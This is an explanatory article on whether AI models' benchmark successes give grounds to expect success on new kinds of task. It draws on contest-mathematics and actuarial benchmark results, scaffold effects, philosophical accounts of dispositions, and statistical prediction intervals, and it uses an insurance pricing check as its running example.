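# Whether AI capabilities transfer to new kinds of task

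## How claims about AI capabilities are made

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do a kind of thing, such as reason or do mathematics. Companies make such claims when they release a model, and businesses rely on them when they decide what work to hand over. The evidence is nearly always a set of scores on particular tasks, but the work people have in mind is often of a kind that nobody has tried the model on. For instance, a model with a high score on competition mathematics may look like a good candidate for checking an insurer's pricing calculation. The question of transfer is whether success on one kind of task gives good grounds to expect success on another. Research on it draws on machine learning, philosophy and the theory of psychological testing.

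### Models, tasks and benchmarks

Most current capability claims concern large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. The function takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A separate procedure uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, producing text one token at a time. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve on some measure. After training, the developer normally leaves the parameters unchanged, so everyone who uses that version of the model uses the same ones. The prompt is the text that a user or a program feeds into the model.

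A task is a piece of work that can go well or badly. A test item is a task that a tester has written down with a rule for scoring the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, also include a public leaderboard as part of a benchmark, since researchers use benchmarks in large part to rank competing models.

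A test item is different from the prompt used to present it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) illustrates the difference with two-digit addition. The item is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum, but the tester still has to choose how to word the question. The same model can score differently on the same item depending on the wording.

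A task family is a set of tasks that share a format, a subject matter and a way of scoring. School arithmetic word problems form one family, while competition mathematics contains several. Every problem in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has a whole number between 0 and 999 as its answer, so a computer can mark it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and in the Putnam competition for undergraduates, contestants write proofs, and graders read them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, also lists research-level statements that a model must prove in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of choice. If all of these contests count as one family, a model that does well on the AIME and then on the IMO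 has not transferred its ability to a new family.

### From a score to a prediction

The system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) officially took part in the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. People can report this result as "30 out of 42", "gold-medal level" or "the model has mathematical reasoning", with less detail each time. "Gold-medal level" leaves out the low scores on two problems, and the claim about mathematical reasoning also leaves out that the result came from an olympiad.

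Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. This is understandable because, as Kearns points out, users care little about any particular mathematics benchmark and want to know whether a system can do mathematics, so that it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

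Suppose, then, that an insurer covers 10,000 drivers and expects 500 claims a year at an average of $2,000 each. The expected cost is $100 per policy, and with $30 added for expenses and profit the premium comes to $130. An analyst wants a model to check this. The multiplication is right, but the figure of 500 claims comes from years when customers paid a larger share of each loss themselves and so claimed less often. The price is too low, and nothing in the arithmetic shows it. The model that the analyst is thinking of using has a high score on competition mathematics. To get from that score to the belief that it will catch the error, the analyst has to reason roughly as follows:

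1. The model succeeded on tasks from certain families (contest problems).
2. So the model has capability C (mathematical reasoning).
3. C covers a new family (checking insurers' pricing calculations).
4. So the model will succeed on tasks in the new family.

The first step is a matter of record, although audits of benchmark quality sometimes undermine that record. C must be narrow enough for contest scores to establish it and also broad enough to cover insurance, and how far it can be both depends on what a capability is.

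On the summary reading, a capability claim only records observed successes, so the step from contest scores to "mathematical reasoning" is safe, but the extension to insurance has no support. On the dispositional reading, the claim is about what the model would do under stated conditions (in one version, what it would reliably do if it "tried"). Contest scores are evidence for this claim, but it covers more than those scores, and it extends to insurance only if the stated conditions include insurance work. On the causal reading, a capability is a real property of the model that produces its scores. This reading gives the extension its strongest support, because the same property could produce results in both families of task. However, it also opens the step from scores to capability to doubts about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure.

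Statistics supports only a small part of the inference from a benchmark score to a claim about capability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, or 86 percent. The true rate for further questions from the same source is probably within about three percentage points of that score. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, even this inference assumes that the questions are independent of the model (its developer must not have trained on them, for example), that they are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. Extending the score to other benchmarks also requires assuming that performance holds steady across related problems and data. Extending it to the task in general requires an argument that the questions capture what matters in the task. A benchmark ten times as large would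 reduce the margin of error to about one percentage point but would not help justify the other assumptions.

Those other assumptions can fail even when the new data closely resemble the old. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking helps someone choose between two models, but the insurer's analyst needs to know how many errors the model will miss and can't learn that from a ranking.

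*INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) provides some more direct evidence for insurance. It draws 12,050 questions from the exams of 16 associations of actuaries, who do insurers' pricing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93.3 percent on questions of standard actuarial knowledge, most of them calculations. It scored 69.2 percent on tasks that required working spreadsheet entries or statistical code, and 56.3 percent on case questions, which came with company documents averaging 58,000 tokens. Five people with actuarial training answered a sample of 300 questions and scored 84.4, 84.9 and 79.6 percent on the same three parts. The model outscored them only on the knowledge questions, which most resemble a mathematics exam, and trailed them on the tasks closer to an actuary's job.

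The case questions count an answer as correct only if the model ticks exactly the right set of options, which probably lowers the 56.3. This strict scoring does not easily explain why GPT-5.5 scored 37 points lower on the cases than on the knowledge questions, while the people scored only about five points lower. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use "jagged" to describe such uneven profiles, in which current models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail on others that most people find simple. Answering exam questions also differs from work tasks such as finding a fault in a colleague's spreadsheet.

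### Two kinds of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two different things. Transfer of performance means that a fixed model that does well on one task family also does well on another. An analyst counts on this when using a finished model on a pricing spreadsheet. Training transfer means that training a model on one task family raises its performance on another. A developer who buys more olympiad problems in the hope of building a better insurance assistant is relying on this second kind.

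Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, tested the first kind by retelling contest problems as practical scenarios. One AIME problem concerns triples of whole numbers no larger than 729. In the first retelling, the numbers become the outputs of three components in an energy system, and the limit is still stated. In the second, they become the step counts of three drones, and the solver must work out the limit, knowing that it is a power of 3 and that 250 steps are allowed but 2,000 are not. GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 as originally written, 24 in the first retelling and 20 in the second. With 30 problems, a loss of three could be luck, but scores dropped for nearly all of the 61 models they tested. Some of the loss in the second retelling must come from the extra work it adds, so not all of it is evidence against transfer.

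The same experiment shows how much the two kinds of transfer can differ. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, solved 10.8 percent of the 2024 AIME problems as written and 6.7 percent in the first retelling. NVIDIA trained it further on mathematics problems to make OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, which solved 72.9 and 52.1 percent. To the extent that those training problems were ordinary contest problems, the 45-point gain on the retold ones is strong training transfer. Yet the trained model still scored 21 points lower on the scenarios than on the original wording, so its own performance transferred only in part. Cao and colleagues also trained models directly on scenario problems, and scores on their benchmark rose. Because these models had practiced on the target kind of problem, their gains don't show transfer to it.

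A newer model's success in a task family where an older one failed is not evidence that a capability transferred or failed to transfer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved none of the 2025 problems in the second retelling, and GPT-5 solved two thirds of them. The two models were trained differently, and the scores don't rule out that GPT-5 had practice on problems of just this sort. Only GPT-4o's own scores in the two families are evidence of whether its capability transferred.

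Fast progress can be mistaken for transfer. In April 2026, the leading models scored below 10 percent on the 25 research-level mathematics problems in *Riemann-Bench* (2026), although they or their close variants solved nearly every problem from the AIME, a mathematics contest. By October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) could cite a computer-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by an OpenAI system. This does not show that contest skill carried over to research, because the models tested in April already had that skill and still did poorly on the research problems.

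### What counts as the model

Claims about a model's capabilities assume that "the model" refers to one thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or content filters. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained function as the model. They treat the tool that cuts text into tokens, the procedure that picks the next token and any standing instructions from the developer as background conditions of a test. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever testers hold fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model.

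The choice matters because a network now usually runs inside a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold: the prompts, tools and control programs that determine what text the network receives, what it can do with its output and how many times it runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the same networks on 50 problems from PutnamBench, which requires Lean proofs of Putnam problems, and 50 from the Physics Cup, a physics contest. They used three arrangements: a direct call with no tools, a coding harness that can run code and check intermediate results, and a full workflow in which a second session reviews the first session's work and sends it back for repair. The table gives the number of problems solved. Zhang and colleagues describe the PutnamBench counts as provisional.

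| Arrangement | GPT-5.6 Sol, PutnamBench | Kimi K3, PutnamBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, Physics Cup | Kimi K3, Physics Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 3 | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| With tools | 46 | 4 | 41 | 37 |
| Full workflow | 50 | 47 | 44 | 42 |

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol "can" write formal Putnam proofs therefore depends on the setup. It solves 3 of 50 problems in one and 46 of 50 in another, with the same parameters. The setup also changes how models compare. On the physics problems, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads GPT-5.6 Sol when both are called directly and trails it when both have tools. The longer workflows also use far more computation, which accounts for part of the gain. A workflow that helps a model greatly on one kind of task may help it much less on another. The full workflow lets GPT-5.6 Sol solve 47 more problems on PutnamBench and 13 more in physics.

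Other controlled comparisons have found similar results. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested models on the six problems of the 2026 olympiad, once in the coding agent supplied by each model's provider and once in the researchers' own harness. Every model with room to improve scored higher in the researchers' harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office and research tasks. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by as much as 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. One of the scaffolds also had a different set of tools, so the 28 points do not measure the effect of scaffold design alone.

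An analyst who infers from contest results that an AI can do insurance work must be referring to the same system in both settings. If the analyst means the network alone, the contest score is weak evidence, because the network earned it in a workflow that included a proof checker. If the analyst means the network together with its workflow, the new task needs the same workflow, and part of it cannot be reproduced there. In the formal contests, a computer rejects every faulty proof and the network tries again, but no program can certify that an insurer has used claims from the right years. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish success in fields without such a reliable check.

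## Capability claims as summaries of past success

On the summary reading, "this model can do mathematics" is only shorthand for a list of past tasks and scores. This reading appeals to people who distrust talk of machines that reason, because it limits every claim to what somebody has observed.

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire took a similar view of human character in 1953. *The frequency concept of disposition*, an article on personality, paraphrases him as holding that to call Mary dominant is to say that "so far" the word fits the general trend in her conduct. Buss and Craik (1983) used the idea to build a method of studying personality in which researchers count acts, such as the dominant acts that two people perform during a week of monitoring. A benchmark score is a similar kind of count.

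### Bridgman and Carnap on untested cases

Much of the material for the summary reading is older than Hampshire and comes from writers who did not quite hold the view. Percy Bridgman, an American physicist, wanted to protect physics from another shock like relativity. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, until Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that physicists should define a concept by the procedure for measuring it: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) notes that people commonly take this as a theory of meaning.

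Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a plot of land, a surveyor lays a rod along it end over end and counts. The same method works on a slow streetcar, if the surveyor climbs aboard, but not on a star or a fast-moving particle. For those, Einstein used other operations, which agree with the rod when the object is at rest. Bridgman held that different sets of operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. He also held that a concept has no meaning where nobody has yet experimented. People will make statements about such regions anyway, and Bridgman asked them to recognize each one as a "conventionalised extrapolation" that only later experiments can justify.

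Applied to AI, this would give every benchmark its own capability. "Mathematics as measured by olympiad problems" and "mathematics as measured by checking spreadsheets" would be two concepts with the same name. Bridgman's view differs slightly from the summary reading because it ties a concept to a kind of test, not to a list of results. On his view, a table that nobody has measured still has a length, which is whatever a measuring rod would show. But his limit on untested regions makes claims of transfer suspect, as the summary reading does. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1962)*, he later relaxed his view and came to think that an indirect connection with instrumental operations was enough.

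The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), found a technical problem with defining a word like "soluble" by a test. The obvious definition is this:

*x* is soluble = whenever anyone puts *x* in water, *x* dissolves.

Suppose "*x* is soluble in water" means that whenever someone puts *x* in water, *x* dissolves. Carnap imagined a wooden match that burnt up without ever being put in water. The definition wrongly makes the match soluble, because in standard logic a "whenever" statement is true if the occasion never arises. A similar definition of a capability fails in the same way. If "*x* can catch pricing errors" means that whenever someone gives *x* a faulty pricing sheet, *x* finds the fault, then a thermostat can catch pricing errors, and so can every model that its developer withdrew before anyone showed it a pricing sheet.

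Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

If anyone puts *x* in water, then *x* is soluble if and only if *x* dissolves.

This gives "soluble" a meaning only for things that somebody has put in water. For the burnt match, the sentence supports neither "soluble" nor "not soluble". Scientists can narrow the gap by adding laws, such as that two pieces of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. By this law, the match was insoluble, because other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve. Carnap stressed that scientists discover such laws by experiment, in cases where the word already has a meaning, and then decide to extend them to the other cases. This law does not help if nobody has ever put any piece of the substance in water.

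In AI, the added law would have to connect two task families, such as "models that solve contest problems also catch pricing errors." Researchers could look for such a law by testing many models on both families, then apply it to a model tested only on contest problems. If nobody has tested any model on a task family, there are no results from which to discover the law.

Unlike Bridgman, Carnap also allowed several tests to introduce a single concept, with one reduction sentence for each. For example, a physicist can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by the movement of a magnetic needle or by the silver it separates out of a solution. Together, the reduction sentences imply that the tests agree, which is a factual claim. Someone who uses both olympiad problems and spreadsheet checks as tests of "mathematical reasoning" is likewise committed to the claim that they agree.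 If a model passes one and fails the other, the two reduction sentences together imply that it both has the capability and lacks it, so one of them must be dropped as a test of it.

### Ryle's inference tickets

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that statements about skills and other dispositions do not report events. "They narrate no incidents," he wrote. For example, calling glass brittle means that it would break if something struck it, which can be true even if the glass never breaks. Ryle was therefore not defending the summary reading, although his denial that a skill is a hidden event behind a person's performance could be read as a claim that there are only performances.

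Ryle called such statements "inference-tickets". Someone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer that Doe understood a French telegram he has read. The same knowledge supports predictions about the future, conclusions about the past and explanations of what Doe does. Doe's past conversations in French are evidence for the statement that he knows French, but the statement itself is about what he can be relied on to do. *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions* points out that on Ryle's account Mary could be gregarious without ever meeting the situations in which she would show it, whereas a frequency-based account depends on how often she has behaved gregariously.

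The difference affects what counts as evidence of skill. Ryle wrote that a single bull's-eye does not settle whether a soldier was skilled or lucky. A skilled soldier can hit the target or come close again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. Perturbation tests apply much the same idea to AI models. Ryle thought that "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" is generally enough to establish that someone can shoot. He considered the variety of the performances important as well as their number, which makes little sense if the claim that someone can shoot is only a count of past hits.

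On Ryle's account, when we say that Doe knows French, we expect him to cope fairly well with most ordinary tasks that involve French. We would not withdraw the claim because he failed to respond to French while asleep or drunk, or because he mistranslated a highly technical treatise. Ryle admitted that "knows French" is vague but thought it no less useful for most purposes. The vagueness does little harm because people roughly agree on which tasks are ordinary for a French speaker. They have much less sense of what is ordinary for a model that writes olympiad proofs and fails at things most people find simple. So Ryle explains how a capability claim can be about untested tasks, but he gives no rule for deciding which ones it covers.

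### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about transfer can use the summary reading to argue as follows:

1. "The model can do mathematics" means only that the model has succeeded on certain recorded tasks.
2. Success on those tasks does not entail success on any other task.
3. So the claim that the model can do mathematics gives no reason to expect success on any other task.

The sceptic's conclusion does not follow from the premises, which show only that a capability claim does not guarantee success on other kinds of task. To conclude that the claim gives no reason to expect such success, the sceptic must also assume that one fact is a reason to expect another only if the first guarantees the second. That assumption would rule out nearly everything people learn from experience. If a thousand matches from a factory have lit, that is a good reason to expect the next one to light, even though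 it is no guarantee.

A weaker conclusion does follow from the first premise alone. If a capability claim only summarizes past results, it gives no reason to expect success on a new task beyond those the results already give. The analyst who argues from contest scores to "mathematical reasoning", and from there to insurance, gains nothing by the middle step. The analyst would still have to explain why results on contest problems should predict results on pricing sheets. The summary reading is probably most useful because it stops people from justifying a prediction just by choosing a broad word for past results.

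The first premise is also doubtful as an account of what people mean. Suppose 1,000 programs each guess the answers to five true-or-false questions. About 31 will get all five right by luck. On the summary reading, those 31 can answer such questions. Nobody would say so, because everyone expects them to get about half of the next five wrong. Objecting that five questions are too few already treats the claim as a prediction, since five answers are enough to summarize past success and too few only to predict later answers.

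Memorized answers cause a similar problem. Ryle described two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote and the other by working it out. Likewise, a model that saw the test questions during training can have the same scores as one that did not. When people learn of the leak, they withdraw the capability claim, even though the model's recorded answers are still correct.

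All induction, meaning reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, goes beyond the record. This includes using a system's results on some contest problems to predict how it will do on the next one, which most sceptics would do without hesitation. A sceptic who claims that results from one task family are no guide to another therefore has to explain why results on one contest problem are evidence about the next but not about tasks outside the family.

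### Which words to project

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed why similarity to past cases does not settle what to expect in new ones. He invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two words fit the evidence equally well, but someone who assumes that all emeralds are grue will expect those first examined after the date to be blue rather than green.

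An invented capability word of the same kind is *contematics*, which a model can do if it solves mathematical problems from contests and fails on all others. A perfect contest record is what we would expect from a model that can do mathematics, and also from one that can do contematics. The analyst who projects "mathematics" expects the model to get the pricing calculation right, while someone who projects "contematics" expects it to get the calculation wrong. Testing the model on a handful of pricing sheets would help to choose between the two words, but another thousand contest problems would not, because the model should solve those in either case.

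"Contematics" seems artificial because its definition contains an exception. Goodman answered the same complaint about "grue" by arguing that which word has the exception depends on which words one starts with. Let *bontematics* be the reverse capability, shown by success on problems from everywhere except contests. A person who had grown up with these two words would think "mathematics" was the word with the exception, because they would have to explain "can do mathematics" as "behaves like a contematics model on contest problems and like a bontematics model on the rest".

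Goodman proposed preferring words he called entrenched, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. "Green" has a long history of such predictions, unlike "grue". "Good at mathematics" has one too, but those predictions were about people. A person who solves olympiad problems has usually also learned a good deal of everyday arithmetic and common sense. A developer can train a model on huge numbers of contest problems because computers can mark the answers, so the difference between contest problems and other problems may matter for a model in a way that it rarely does for a person.

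Chen and colleagues' actuarial exam results give some support to this worry. GPT-5.5 did far worse on the case questions than on standard knowledge, while people with actuarial training did only slightly worse. The description "good at actuarial questions" could therefore be projected from one part of the test to the other for those people, but not for the model. Something narrower, like "good at self-contained actuarial questions", would have described the model better, which shows that a description with an odd-looking exception built in can be the one that predicts correctly.

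### What ten scores support

After discussing Hampshire, the psychologists' article on dispositions describes an account by the philosopher William Alston, in which part of what we assert about a person concerns how they act given a "representative set of situations". If an AI's record comes from a representative set of task families, it supports a definite statistical prediction about the next family.

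Suppose a tester gives a model ten task families, each with 100 items. The scores are 98, 95, 94, 92, 90, 90, 88, 85, 80 and 58 percent. The model has answered 870 of the 1,000 items correctly, so its mean score is 87 percent.

The simplest way to calculate a margin of error is to treat the 1,000 items as independent draws from a single pool. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is then the square root of 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.06 percentage points. The average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve fairly closely, and 95 percent of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. This gives a margin of 2.1 points and a range of about 85 to 89 percent.

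The calculation is a poor guide to new families because it assumes that items are independent, and items within a family are not. Learning that an item comes from the weakest family, for example, should lower its expected success rate from 87 percent to 58 percent. Statisticians call such groups of related items clusters. For predicting success on a new family, the tester has ten pieces of evidence, one per family, rather than 1,000.

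The tester therefore measures how much the families differ. Squaring each family's distance from 87 and adding the results gives 1,172. Dividing by nine (one less than the number of families) gives a variance of 130, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 11.4 points. The standard error of the mean of ten families is 11.4 divided by the square root of ten, or 3.6 points. With only ten families the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the tester replaces 1.96 with 2.26, a figure from the *t* distribution that allows for this. The range for the mean over all families of this kind is about 79 to 95.

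A prediction for one new family has to be wider still, because the new family will differ from the true mean (variance 130) and the tester's estimate of that mean is also off (variance 13). The variances add up to 143, and the square root of that is 12.0. Multiplying by 2.26 gives 27 points either side of 87, or 60 to 114. No score can exceed 100, so the 95 percent prediction interval runs from about 60 to 100.

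| What the tester wants to estimate | Standard error used | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on more items from the same ten families | 1.06 | 85 to 89 |
| Mean score over all families of this kind | 3.6 | 79 to 95 |
| Score on 100 items from one new family | 12.0 | 60 to 100 |

All three ranges come from the same record. The narrow range is a good estimate if the model will only see more items from these ten families, but the analyst with a new kind of task needs the wide one.

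Testing more families narrows the prediction interval only a little. With 100 families and the same spread, the tester would know the mean to within about two points, but the lower end of the prediction interval would rise only from 60 to about 64. The interval stays wide because the families differ, and testing more of them doesn't make the next one any more like the average.

The lower end of the prediction interval also depends heavily on a single result. Without the family that scored 58, the mean would be 90 and the interval would run from about 77 to the maximum score. A tester who happened not to include that family would have reported these higher figures in good faith.

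The normal approximation is rough here too. It assumes that the family scores follow a bell curve, but nine are bunched between 80 and 98 and one is far below. The upper limit of 114 is another sign of a poor fit. A cruder argument avoids the bell curve. If the tester draws eleven families in the same way, each is equally likely to score lowest, leaving ties aside, so there is a one in eleven chance, or about 9 percent, that the last family drawn will score below all of the first ten. The normal calculation gives about a 2 percent chance of a score below 58. The truth may be nearer to 9 percent, and anyone for whom a bad failure would be expensive should not rely on the 60.

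### Generalizability theory

Educational and psychological testers have faced the same problem for decades, since a pupil's mark depends on which essay topics came up and who marked the essays. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a general treatment of the problem, known as generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with language models, describes the theory's subject as how far a score generalizes to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The researcher names what is being measured and lists the conditions that could have been different, called facets. A first study estimates how much each facet contributes to the variation in scores. The researcher then uses those estimates to calculate how dependable the scores would be with more prompts, raters or items.

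In the ten-family example, the variance between family scores is 130. Luck in the choice of 100 items accounts for only about 10 of this, and real differences between families account for the other 120. Testing more items per family would reduce only the part due to luck, so even with unlimited items in each of the ten families, the lower end of the prediction interval would move only from 60 to about 61.

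*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds the same kind of ceiling in benchmarks where one language model grades the answers of others. Its formula splits a score into parts for the system, the item, the judge and their combinations. One part comes from particular judges favoring particular systems, and only adding judges shrinks it. The paper calls "run more items" the field's reflexive response to noise and says it is futile against this part.

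The theory also requires researchers to choose whether to treat each facet as random or fixed, and no data can determine that choice. A facet is random if the conditions in the study are a sample from a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats individual writing tasks and raters as random, because they stand for others like them, but treats the two types of writing task as fixed, because it assumes every version of the test will include the same two. Its results can therefore extend to new tasks of those two types but not to a third type. In the ten-family example, the range of 85 to 89 applies if the families are treated as fixed, and the range of 60 to 100 applies if they are treated as random.

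This choice corresponds closely to the dispute over what a capability claim means. Someone who treats the families as fixed claims something only slightly broader than the record, while someone who treats them as random claims that the record is a fair sample of a wider class of tasks. The second person has to show that the sample is fair.

### Choosing the comparison class

The prediction interval assumes that the new family is drawn from the same population as the old ones, and in the same way. Statisticians use a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that nothing known in advance gives reason to expect a higher score from one family than from another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what this requires even when only the wording of a prompt changes. The wordings must measure the same construct,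 and the researcher must hold constant the task or rubric, the answer format and the scoring mode, among other things. Task families, by definition, differ in most of these respects.

No one draws task families at random, either. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where answers are easy to collect and mark, while a business picks its tasks for other reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no direct test can establish that data are independent draws from one distribution. They recount a case in which results from one source did not extend to another. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to a contest to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, using data from a long-running survey of families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores included 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A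 later study of people in their forties, however, reached 0.53 for hourly wages. The contest's six outcomes were not a fair sample of life outcomes, since they all came from one survey, which concentrated on poorer urban families and asked about a volatile age.

Even a tester with plenty of data has to decide which past tasks to count. This is the reference-class problem. A case belongs to many classes, and success rates differ between them. The pricing check is a mathematical task, a task with company documents and a task in which the error lies outside the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's record on the actuarial exam questions would suggest a success rate of about 93 percent if the tester counts the check as standard actuarial knowledge, and about 56 percent if it counts as a case with documents.

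A narrower class contains results that are more like the task at hand, but fewer of them. Suppose that the family with a score of 58 in the earlier example consists of calculations with out-of-date figures. It is then the closest match to the pricing check, and 58 is a more sensible forecast than 87. But the analyst cannot measure spread from a single family, and so cannot put a prediction interval around the 58. Using all ten families makes an interval possible again, but it treats the pricing check as no more like the weakest family than like the strongest.

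The ten scores aren't enough to determine which class to use. The weakest family might differ from the others in its subject, in the length of its documents or in having errors that no calculation reveals. Each explanation fits the scores equally well but leads to a different forecast for the insurer.

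## Capability as what a model would do if it tried

On the dispositional reading, to say that a model has a capability is to say what it would do under stated conditions. Ryle's example of brittle glass fits this pattern, but skills fit it less well, since a person who knows French may decide not to speak it. The philosopher Victoria McGeer distinguishes the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, from the habits and skills of agents.

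A philosophical tradition that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the 1910s holds that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to AI, proposing roughly that a model is capable of whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Much of their work goes into defining "tried" for a system that may have no intentions.

### Luck, bad light and memorized vases

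Harding and Sharadin criticize a crude test that asks a model one question and credits it with the ability if it answers correctly. They illustrate the problem by imagining a test of whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Kevin could get one vase right by luck, so the account requires reliability. In its extreme case, a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of writing out a correct proof of any theorem, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. How reliable a model must be depends on the ability. For example, a single instance of hate speech may be a concern.

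Some machine learning researchers use "capability" for something much weaker. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if each attempt has more than a small chance of success, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 0.01 and 500 attempts, this comes to 99.3 percent. That is enough for formal proofs, which a computer can check, but the insurer's analyst would have 500 different reports and no way to pick out the correct one. In the weaker sense, someone who only guesses also counts as capable, since a person guessing at a question with four options has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

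*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a success rate clearly above zero before crediting a model with a capability, to exclude lucky guesses. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true success rate is probably below 3 ÷ 128, or about 2.3 percent, and the paper treats the task as beyond the model's ability.

An average score can hide whether a model has lost the ability to do a task or only the ability to do it reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and several attempts at each. The model starts out solving nine tasks every time and the tenth never, so the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time are both 90 percent. If it loses three more tasks completely, both shares fall to 60 percent. If it instead solves each of the nine only on some attempts, the first share stays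 at 90 percent and the second falls to zero. The analyst should care about the second share, because a pricing check that works only on some days is of little use.

Kevin may also fail even though he has the skill, perhaps because he is distracted or the room is dark. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and what someone does on a particular occasion performance. Harding and Sharadin complain that AI evaluations often ignore the difference. A model may fail when the prompt contains only the question and succeed when the prompt adds worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so Harding and Sharadin hold that its competence is the same too.

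This suggests a simple definition, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use this definition, but they reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. If Kevin has seen every vase in the test before and memorized the labels, his perfect score shows only that he recognizes those vases. Or he may be sorting the vases by how damaged they are, and get them right because the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

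Memorized test data creates the same problem for AI. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. Harding and Sharadin's simplest example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly answers 57, but this is no evidence that it can add. With a second prompt, the model must output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and it happens to pick 57.

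### A test for trying

Their own definition adds the missing condition:

A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the part about explanation, and they say it doesn't matter whether the word is accurate. They propose a practical test for it: the output should change when the tester makes a change relevant to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

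For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and writing "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant one. The model told to output 57 fails the first part, because it still answers 57 when the sum is 58. The model told to pick a random number fails the second part, because its answer is likely to change when the tester replaces the plus sign with "plus".

In this test, the tester should choose changes that alter the right answer. A perfect adder would answer 57 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33, so swapping one for the other would show nothing. Longer outputs also vary in wording from one run to the next, so the tester should compare the answers rather than the exact text.

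A model can try to do a task and fail. If it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the tester words the questions, its outputs look like failed attempts at addition. The same outputs would also fit a model that adds the numbers correctly and then adds one. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior alone cannot always settle which explanation is better, and that researchers may have to look inside the network.

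They turn the definition into a protocol:

1. Choose one way of testing X, including what counts as success, and write many test items.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every item under each set of conditions.
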